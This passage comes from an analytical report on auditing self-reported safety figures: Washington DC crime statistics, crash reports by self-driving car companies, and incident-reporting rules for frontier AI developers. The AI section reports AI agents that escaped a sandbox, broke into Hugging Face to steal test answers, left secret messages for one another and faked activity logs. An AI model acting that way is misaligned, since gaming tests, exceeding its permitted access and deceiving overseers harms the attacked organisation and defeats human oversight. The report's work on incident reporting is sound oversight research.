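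The House Oversight Committee's press release for the report, *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025), accused Smith of having "deliberately manipulated" crime data. The interviews don't establish this. In the armed-assault example, the commander attributed the decision to an executive assistant chief and gave no first-hand account of an order from Smith. In another example, Smith said she would rather a commander "make something up" than have no answer, but she was complaining about a late report of a school fight, not about how someone had classified a crime.

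The Democrats quoted commanders who denied any pressure to change classifications, including the one who had described the fear of transfers. That commander's two statements can both be true, since an officer may fear punishment for bad numbers without anyone suggesting a false classification. Another commander, who had described the misfiled burglaries, nevertheless pointed out that districts have an incentive to report accurately, because a district that hides crime may lose officers to other districts. Both parties chose their quotations from transcripts that the majority had not released, so outsiders could not check either selection.

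Internal affairs investigators did not accuse Smith of ordering lower numbers, and she did not speak to them. She resigned in December 2025 and said in her farewell speech that she would never compromise her integrity "for a few crime numbers". Several officials thought her treatment of subordinates had made them more willing to manipulate figures. Her leadership may have made the problem worse, but it cannot have started it. FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* reports that the prosecutors' draft cited witnesses who described deliberate downgrading in the years before her tenure too.

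The accused officers may contest their dismissals for years. By July 2026, 11 of the 13 were still on leave and two had left the department, according to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026).

### The record system

The inspector general's staff examined whether the department's controls could have caught errors, drawing partly on the 2013 review of New York's police. They did not try to determine whether past crime data were accurate or whether particular cases were labeled correctly. They alleged no fraud, but their report does not rule it out, because they did not re-classify case files to look for it.

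Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit outside the patrol chain of command compared each report's classification with its narrative and could send reports back. The department disbanded the unit while changing records systems and never replaced it. More than a decade later, rules from 2003 and 2012 still assigned duties to the unit. The division responsible for finding risks within the department had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting.

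The current records system, Mark43, let officers submit a report with no narrative. In a sample of 107 reports that supervisors had rejected, 66 lacked an adequate narrative or other required information. In 13 cases the supervisor gave no reason for the rejection.

Authorised users could also change the classification of an approved report without a second approval or notifying the officer who wrote it. The system logged these edits, but no unit routinely reviewed the logs. These gaps can also hurt an honest supervisor, who may have no written reason on file to defend a correction made years earlier.

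In voluntary interviews, staff told the inspectors that some supervisors had influenced classifications to match the crime trends they wanted. The inspectors did not measure how often this happened.

### Did violence fall?

Recorded violent crime in Washington fell 35% from 2023 to 2024. Homicides fell 32%, robberies 39% and armed assaults 27%, according to *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org. As in New York, the anchor series (homicides) fell by more than a category that is easier to downgrade (here, armed assaults).

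The crime analyst Jeff Asher told FactCheck.org in August 2025 that the city's murder figures were "very reliable". They nearly matched the figures that police sent to the FBI, and their trend closely followed both the Gun Violence Archive, an independent list of shootings, and the city health department's dashboard of firearm injuries. The match with the FBI figures is weak evidence because the same police department supplies both sets. Emergency visits for gunshot wounds are better evidence because hospitals record them. But these sources cover only killings and shootings, so they cannot show whether police recorded thefts and burglaries correctly.

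Asher also thought that the department's public website probably exaggerated the fall in crime, while its reports to the FBI did not seem to. This may be because, as the inspector general found, the few reviewers remaining after 2013 concentrated on meeting the FBI's requirements, and so checked the federal figures more closely than the public ones. Asher added that under-reporting usually has an innocent cause, and that robberies had fallen by similar amounts in every district, which one dishonest commander could not have arranged.

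He returned to the question in October 2025, after the federal takeover had ended, with data from several sources. The House Democrats cite his reassessment, *Re-Evaluating Washington DC's Crime Trends*, to support their statement that police and FBI figures both show crime falling from a peak in 2023. He said on The Weekly Reload Podcast's *Did Trump's DC Takeover Lower Crime?* (2025) that the data also showed some noticeable changes during the takeover.

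Marimon's *Reported Violent Gun Crime Trends* gives police totals of 5,336 violent crimes in 2023 and 2,473 in 2025, a fall of 54%. If police recorded every case correctly in 2023 but removed a share *d* of cases in 2025 by downgrading them, the true number in 2025 was 2,473 / (1 − *d*). Downgrading would account for the whole decline if *d* were about 54%.

| Share of violent crimes removed in 2025 | True number in 2025 | True fall since 2023 |
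|---|---|---|
| None | 2,473 | 54% |
| 10% | 2,748 | 49% |
| 20% | 3,091 | 42% |
| 54% | 5,336 | None |

If violent crime had not fallen at all, police would have had to remove more than half of all violent crimes from the 2025 count to produce the published fall. None of the inquiries found removals on anything close to that scale. If police were already removing some cases in 2023, as the testimony about earlier years suggests, the effect on the trend would be smaller still. Violence in Washington therefore almost certainly fell a great deal, even though some supervisors downgraded cases and the published figures may have overstated the fall. Trump was wrong that violent crime was rising, but the doubts about the city's statistics had a real basis.

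### Why the FBI and the city disagree

For 2025 the city counted 126 homicides and the FBI's system 116. The inspector general considers both figures correct, because the two systems count differently:

- The city uses offence definitions from local law, while the FBI uses its own. An assault with pepper spray may be a simple assault in the city's figures and an aggravated assault in the FBI's.
- The city counts incidents, under the most serious offence in each. The FBI counts victims, and up to ten offences per incident.
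- The city's figures cover only its own police department, while the FBI's also include agencies such as the transit police.
- The city assigns a crime to the day someone reported it, and the FBI to the day it took place.

The FBI's homicide figure was lower by ten, even though counting victims and including more agencies should both have made it higher. Differences in dates or definitions must have more than offset those two effects. For example, if someone attacked in 2024 died in 2025, the two systems might count the death in different years.

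Gaps between a city's crime figures and the FBI's are common. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, leaves out a city's figures for an offence if they differ from the FBI's by 25%. In its mid-2025 report, it could use aggravated assault figures from only 23 of 42 cities. A gap is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, but it is stronger evidence if it widens while the definitions stay the same.

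### The rise in armed assaults

In 2026 the city's figures began to move in different directions. The table uses the Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) to compare 2026 up to 16 October with the same period of 2025.

| Offence | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 112 | 81 | −28% |
| Sex abuse | 81 | 77 | −5% |
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | 733 | 1,037 | +41% |
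| Robbery | 1,096 | 1,060 | −3% |

The four categories together rose 12%, but without armed assaults they fell 5.5%. A real rise of two-fifths in armed assaults would be odd when homicides fell by more than a quarter, although luck and medical care affect how many attacks are fatal. As in Los Angeles, better recording is a plausible alternative explanation. In February 2026 the department introduced mandatory training on how to classify crimes, and the investigations gave supervisors a strong reason not to downgrade anything. New staff who review reports cannot be the cause, because the department expected them to start in August and armed assaults were already up 37% by mid-May.

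If the true number of armed assaults fell 3%, as robberies did, police must have recorded 1.46 times as large a share of them in 2026 as in 2025. Even if they recorded every armed assault in 2026, they would have missed almost a third in 2025. The 3% is only an illustration, because nobody knows how the true number changed. Data on emergency visits for gunshot and stab wounds would help to settle the question. The counts of aggravated assault, felony assault and endangerment would also help, because they should have fallen in 2026 if police had stopped using those categories for armed assaults.

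### The dispute over emergency calls

The police department accepted all the inspector general's recommendations except part of one. It declined to have its new review staff compare police reports with the emergency calls that led to them. It argued that call takers work for a separate city office, use broad categories and have no training in the criminal code, so an officer at the scene will often classify an incident differently. The department said that starting from the call would be neither practical nor useful.

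The inspector general replied that a difference between the call and the report need not be an error. The comparison would be used to find calls that should have led to a report but did not, and reports that someone had later changed improperly. In August 2025, for instance, a police supervisor told a dispatcher to record three calls under one complaint number, believing they were about a single event. The dispatcher asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries close together. Staff said such cases were uncommon.

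The department's objection assumes that reviewers would treat every mismatch as a mistake, which the inspector general had not proposed. If the dispatcher had not asked, a reviewer who read only police reports would have found one correctly labelled burglary and no sign of the other two. Reviewers can also use call data without judging individual calls. Suppose 60 of every 100 burglary calls normally lead to a burglary report, and the number falls to 40 in one district while staying the same in the others. Call takers' lack of legal training cannot explain the change if the same office answers calls for the whole city. Reviewers could then listen to a sample of that district's calls and ask the callers what happened.

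## Crash counts reported by makers of self-driving vehicles

When a self-driving car hits something, the company that runs it is rarely the only one with a record. Police may write a report, an insurer may receive a claim, a hospital may treat someone, and a federal register lists fatal crashes. Outsiders can therefore check companies' crash counts more thoroughly than most figures that AI developers publish about themselves. News coverage is a poor substitute for these records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared press-based records of autonomous-vehicle incidents with the collision reports that companies must file in California, and found no significant correlation between them, even allowing for delays of up to six months.

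### The federal reporting order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required certain companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order, which covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert.

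A company must report a crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This prevents it from leaving out crashes in which the system handed control back at the last moment. The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it has not verified the facts.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires companies to report within five days any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which any vehicle needs towing. Operators of these systems must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if their car was the only vehicle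 involved or struck something. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day.

The previous version, which NHTSA issued in 2023, covered more crashes. The table assumes that each crash meets no other reporting criterion.

| Crash | 2023 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Another car bumps a self-driving car, causing $600 of damage | Monthly report | No report |
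| A self-driving car bumps another car, causing $600 of damage | Monthly report | Monthly report |
| A Level 2 car needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| A cyclist swerves, and a Level 2 car avoids the cyclist but hits another car | Report within one day | No report |
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Report within one day | Report within five days |

The change in the first row could remove many crashes from the counts. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports on 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024. In exactly half of them (368), the self-driving vehicle had stopped and the crash was too minor for a reasonable person to have reported it to the police. Many such crashes would no longer need a report, though damage to a sensor can easily cost more than $1,000.

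Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes a month, 40 of them minor bumps by other drivers. When the new rule excludes those bumps, the published count falls to 60. If the fleet then grows by two-thirds, the count returns to 100 and crashes seem not to have increased, although the true number has risen to about 167. An auditor can avoid this break by comparing only crashes that both versions of the rule cover, such as those with an airbag deployment.

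The number of records can also fall even if the number of crashes does not. The old order required every company involved in a crash to report it, so General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed reports on Cruise's cars. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and found only 977 separate incidents. The new order usually requires only one company to report each crash.

NHTSA made these changes to the definitions openly. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explained that reports of minor bumps had rarely helped its investigations. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the scaling back and called the removal of Level 2 tow-aways the most notable change. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the current rules and declined to require independent verification, which it thought would delay reports. It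 does compare the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation.

### What a count can conceal

A company could leave a crash out of its count without denying that it happened. It estimates the damage itself, so if another driver bumped its vehicle and did $1,100 of damage, it could put the figure at $900 and not count the crash. It could also describe an automated driving system as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, for which fewer crashes must be reported. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies have mistaken each type of system for the other, but the agency does not suggest that they did so on purpose.

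For Level 2 cars, crashes that manufacturers don't know about are probably a bigger problem than crashes they relabel. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars send back little data may never learn of a crash. A manufacturer with better data connections can report more crashes because it learns of more of them.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage either, and estimates of it can mislead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 254 Waymo crashes in San Francisco and 74 in Austin, Texas, between June 2025 and April 2026. Its mileage estimates give Austin the higher rate, 10.2 crashes per million miles against 7.0 in San Francisco. But the paper based its Austin estimate, 7.3 million miles, on the city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. Waymo's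 later figures imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone, so the true rate there was probably much lower.

### Cruise and the missing fact

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left the dragging out of its first written reports.

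Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the agency concluded the company had misrepresented safety information. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions.

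A law firm hired by Cruise had earlier blamed poor leadership and found no proof that executives meant to deceive regulators. The firm reported that staff had tried to show officials the full video but that connection problems interfered. Cruise's later admission is stronger evidence than the firm's report because it went against the company's interests, though companies also make admissions to avoid a trial.

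Cruise reported a collision with an injured pedestrian but did not mention that its vehicle had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise did not reclassify the crash, and the federal count would have been the same if the report had included the dragging. Comparing totals therefore could not have exposed the omission. Someone had to compare Cruise's account with the video or another account of the same crash.

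General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise is not among the companies named in the 2025 order.

### Tesla's late reports and its safety comparison

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query into whether Tesla was meeting its crash-reporting duties. The agency had received many reports from Tesla of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

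Late reports make recent months look safer than they were, just as New York's first crime figures looked better than its revised ones. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash and the date of the first report, so an auditor can measure each company's usual delay and leave out the months that are still incomplete. A company may learn of a crash late, so a long delay does not prove a violation.

For years Tesla published safety figures comparing crashes per mile with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, to a national average. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but the national average was based on police-reported crashes, many of which set off no airbag. Critics also objected that drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

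The mix of roads alone can create a large difference in crash rates. Suppose all cars have one crash per million miles on highways and four on other roads. If Autopilot does 90% of its driving on highways, it will have 1.3 crashes per million miles. If other cars do 30% of their driving on highways, they will have 3.1. Autopilot would appear 58% safer even though it was no safer on either kind of road.

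Tesla called its method conservative because it counted any crash in which Autopilot had switched off within five seconds before impact. That answers the suspicion that Tesla ignored last-second handovers, but not the objections about roads and crash definitions. The federal order uses a 30-second window, so an auditor who compares Tesla's figures with its federal reports should expect some crashes to appear only in the federal reports.

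### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes far more data than the order requires. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and compares its crashes with police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
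| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes (about 183, 80 and 3, based on the published figures). They leave out uncertainty about the human benchmark, which may be larger than the chance variation. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for injury crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

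Waymo also weights its benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is reasonable because busy districts have more crashes per mile, but it has a large effect. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, using police data for the whole urban area, found 1.27. Correcting their figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9, which would put Waymo's rate 64% below the benchmark instead of 90%. This comparison is rough because the periods differ. Waymo publishes the geographic data that an auditor would need to test the weighting.

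#### An outside study

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers fund. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to police. At least two of the three researchers agreed on each case, or all three settled it by discussion. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. By city, Waymo's rate ranged from 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for a reliable estimate.

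The study is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that such descriptions often leave out important facts. Jang used an AI model to classify, from the companies' narratives alone, whether each crash was serious enough to report to police. Among 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model classified 240 as not reportable, and 237 of those narratives did not mention the police. The model's output also tended to reflect the company's point of view. In 26 crashes the points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other party, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7.

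Human readers may make similar mistakes. Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative, but their percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they judged reportable. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of the 64 counted. The readers dismissed 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor, and they would have to be wrong about 139 of them, or 45%, to erase the difference. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the dismissed crashes. If police were involved in the same share of Waymo's dismissed crashes, and all of those should have been counted, Waymo's total would rise to about 113, and its rate would still be 44% lower than that of human drivers.

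#### Objections and insurance claims

About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between self-driving and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and it reports a similar reduction in airbag deployments. This is good evidence that crashes fell overall, but part of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats.

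Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites other critics who object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, added that overall totals can serve as public relations by playing down unusual failures and minor incidents.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo's cars had nine property claims and two injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected at the average human rate. Allowing only for chance, the intervals for these reductions are roughly 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for injuries. Compared with drivers of recent models only, the reductions were still 86% and 90%,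 which suggests that older cars in the human average explain little of the difference.

Insurance claims are a useful check on Waymo's reports to NHTSA because an injured person has a strong reason to file one regardless of what Waymo reports. But claims mostly cover crashes for which someone holds Waymo responsible, and they can be filed years after the crash. The research using claims was also not independent of Waymo. Three of the six people who wrote an earlier Swiss Re study, which covered 3.8 million miles, also co-wrote Waymo's own crash-rate papers.

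On this evidence, Waymo's cars very probably crash less per mile than human drivers in the areas studied, though the 82% figure for the difference is less certain than it looks. By autumn 2026 the company had about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten cities, according to Infobae. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

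### Matching one city's records

An auditor could test whether Waymo's list is complete by matching it to police reports in Austin. NHTSA's file gives only the month of each crash, but Waymo publishes a list that links federal report numbers to the day and location of each crash. Waymo's comparisons leave out legally parked cars and crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, so the auditor should start with NHTSA's file and use Waymo's list to add the dates. The auditor would then ask the police for every crash report that names Waymo as a vehicle's owner, and match those reports to the crashes in the combined data by date, time, place and type of collision.

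Police were involved in roughly a quarter of the crashes in the records that Teoh and colleagues studied. At that rate, about 18 of the 74 Austin crashes would have involved police. The true number should be somewhat higher, since companies no longer report many minor bumps. Suppose the police hold 22 reports and 20 of them match.

| Result | Number | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | 20 | The company reported the crash, but its details may still be wrong |
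| Company report only | 54 | Usually a crash too minor for a police report, or a failed match |
| Police report only | 2 | A crash the order does not cover, a failed match, or a missing company report |

The 54 unmatched company reports are a reason not to compare a company's full crash count with police counts for human drivers. They are not a sign of wrongdoing. An unmatched report is surprising only if it describes a serious injury, in which case the auditor should search again under nearby dates and addresses.

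The two unmatched police reports matter more. A human may have been driving the Waymo car with the system off, or another driver may have caused less than $1,000 of damage. If neither explanation fits a report and a wider search finds no match, Waymo probably failed to report that crash, since it would very likely have known about a collision that brought police to its car.

In this example, Waymo's reports include 20 of the 22 police-reported crashes, or 91%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 99%, so the auditor would need to combine several cities to judge completeness. Capture–recapture would not give a reliable estimate of crashes missing from both sets of reports, because a company is less likely to leave out a crash that police already know about.

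The auditor should then compare the two reports in each of the 20 matched pairs. If police recorded a serious injury and the company a minor one, the company may have misclassified the crash, or may have filed its report before doctors diagnosed the injury. The order requires an update once the company learns of a more severe injury, so the auditor can check for one. Differences between the two narratives could also reveal an omission like Cruise's.

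Reports of deaths are fewer but can be checked more reliably. *Data*, a Tucson news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a federal report from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit him. The federal register of fatal crashes should include that death. If the register lists a death in a crash with a Waymo car and the company's reports do not, the auditor should find out whether the automated system was on. The auditor can use the register to check whether Waymo reported the deaths it had to, but there are too few deaths to compare Waymo's fatality rate with that of human drivers.

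## Incident reports from developers of general-purpose AI

When a chatbot harms someone, or an *AI agent* (a model that works through a task by itself over many steps) does something dangerous, the developer's log is usually the fullest record, whereas outsiders usually have their own records of a car crash. Developers of general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also make the first decision about whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. An auditor therefore has to start with those definitions and what they leave out.

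### What developers must report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

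- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain types, such as help with a biological weapon.
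- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. Under California's rule, a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is finished, but New York's reasonable-belief condition rules out that argument.

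The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The code gives them two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

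The code also requires much more information than California does. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

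Outsiders will see very little of this.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force | Individual reports are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027 the state produces an annual report with anonymised totals |
| New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | Individual reports are exempt. Annual reports with anonymised totals start on 1 January 2028 |
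| EU | In force | Nothing requires the AI Office or the developer to publish individual reports |

Anonymised totals make it impossible to calculate a divergence ratio for any one developer. If California reports three incidents in a year, nobody outside the state government can match them to a news story or a victim's account. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could compare developers' reports with the public's, because it receives both through the same web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But it is legally required to review only the developers' reports, and the annual totals cover only incidents that it has reviewed.

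### Where a case could leave the count

The table maps the main boundaries in these rules.

| Boundary | Counts | Does not count | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Critical" (California) | Thieves take a model's weights, and someone is injured as a result | The same theft causes only financial loss below $1 billion | Records of injuries and losses |
| "Serious" (EU) | Serious harm to someone's health | Minor harm to someone's health | Medical records |
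| Malfunction or misuse (California) | An agent escapes control and injures one person | A user directs the agent to injure one person | The user's instructions and the agent's log |
| Deployment or test (California) | A model dangerously deceives its developer during ordinary work | It does the same in a test designed to elicit deception | A test plan dated before the test |
| Harm or near miss (California) | An agent escapes control and injures a patient | Staff stop the agent in time | Logs, and the hospital's account |

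The boundary between malfunction and misuse may be the easiest to exploit. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that injures one person, but it normally has to report misuse by a user only if the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. The law does not define "loss of control", so a developer can avoid mandatory reporting by blaming the user. It may then describe the incident in a voluntary report on misuse, or not at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such reports, according to the Future of Life Institute, but they are a poor substitute for a count of incidents. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

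Splitting can also lower the count, as it did with thefts in New York. The catastrophic threshold applies to a single incident, so if a model helps with ten attacks that each seriously injure six people, the 60 victims are added together only if the attacks are classified as one incident.

Even within SB 53, whether an event counts as a critical safety incident can depend on which part of the law applies. The part that protects whistleblowers counts a theft of model weights if it leads to any loss of property, while the part on reporting requires death or injury. An employer might therefore not have to report a theft that is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower part.

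Leaving out most near misses can also delay an auditor in detecting a trend, because near misses are usually much more common than disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes them by defining an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. Wei and Heim studied nine industries with established reporting systems and found that people trust a system more when the body that receives their reports cannot punish them. American aviation's voluntary system, for example, is run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

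### The breach that California did not count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a *sandbox*, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

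Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". But on 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had found the answer less clear in July. Nobody was hurt, so only the rule on deception could apply. Its exclusion for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and the agents attacked a real company. But the agents might have used every available means to solve the task without deceiving OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest requirement to prove would be a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

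Some of the best evidence of deception came after the official had spoken. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, though it doesn't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. An auditor would want to know whether the state reconsidered its decision given the new evidence.

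The state reads this as a narrow definition rather than a reclassification. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and testing. None of the major new laws listed in National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) makes that change. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

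The investigation also had limits that affect any incident count based on it. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. A count limited to those 18 days would not include it.

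### What outside records can add

Several public databases list AI incidents, but they draw on overlapping sources and so are not fully independent of one another. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, often based on news stories, and its editors check them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes 1,600 incidents from that database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of harm and severity, so it adds no new cases. The initiative has spot-checked the classifications but has not completed a systematic validation, so an apparent rise in severe incidents could come from the classifier. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles.

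All three therefore depend heavily on what journalists notice. Press-based records matched companies' own reports of self-driving car crashes poorly, and they may cover harm from chatbots even less well, because much of it happens in private conversations.

The databases also lack a denominator. If *U* is the number of times people use AI, *h* is the share of uses that cause an incident, and *p* is the share of incidents that reach the database, the published count is

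*C* = *U* × *h* × *p*

The OECD's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). If use doubled over those months and the press covered the same share of incidents, the risk per use fell by about a quarter. If use and risk stayed the same, the press covered about 50% more incidents. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation more because the government knows how safe it is per mile. For AI, only the developers know the amount of use, *U*. They would also have to choose a sensible unit, since a single use may be a short question or an agent working for days.

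Court filings come from people whose interests are opposed to the developer's, and a court can force a company to produce internal documents. But a victim has to know what happened and find a lawyer before suing, and the case may take years. The claims in a complaint are allegations, which an auditor should not count as established incidents.

When an AI agent attacks an organisation, that organisation may hold the best outside record of the incident. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the breach with its own systems and described more than 17,000 automated actions. A researcher could use Hugging Face's logs to confirm when the attack took place and what the agents did on its servers, but not what instructions the agents had received. The public learned from OpenAI whose models they were.

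#### Why capture–recapture is fragile here

Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents and a press-based database lists 50 involving the same developer's models. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 348 incidents if 5 are on both lists, and about 99 if 20 are.

The lower estimate could easily be misleading. When a developer announces an incident, reporters write about it and someone adds it to the database, which creates extra matches between the two lists. Signatories to the EU code are also supposed to look for serious incidents in media reports and incident databases, which creates more matches when they report what they find. Incidents that a developer conceals and no reporter discovers will be missing from both lists, so the estimate will usually be too low.

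The lists must also use the same unit of counting. An auditor could count the Hugging Face breach as one incident, as 700 attacks (one per agent), or as 17,000 actions. Unless the auditor sets a counting rule before matching the lists, the choice of unit can change the result more than any real difference between them.

### A precedent from social media

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large social media platforms to send a public database a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, and to publish periodic transparency reports, which outsiders can compare with those records.

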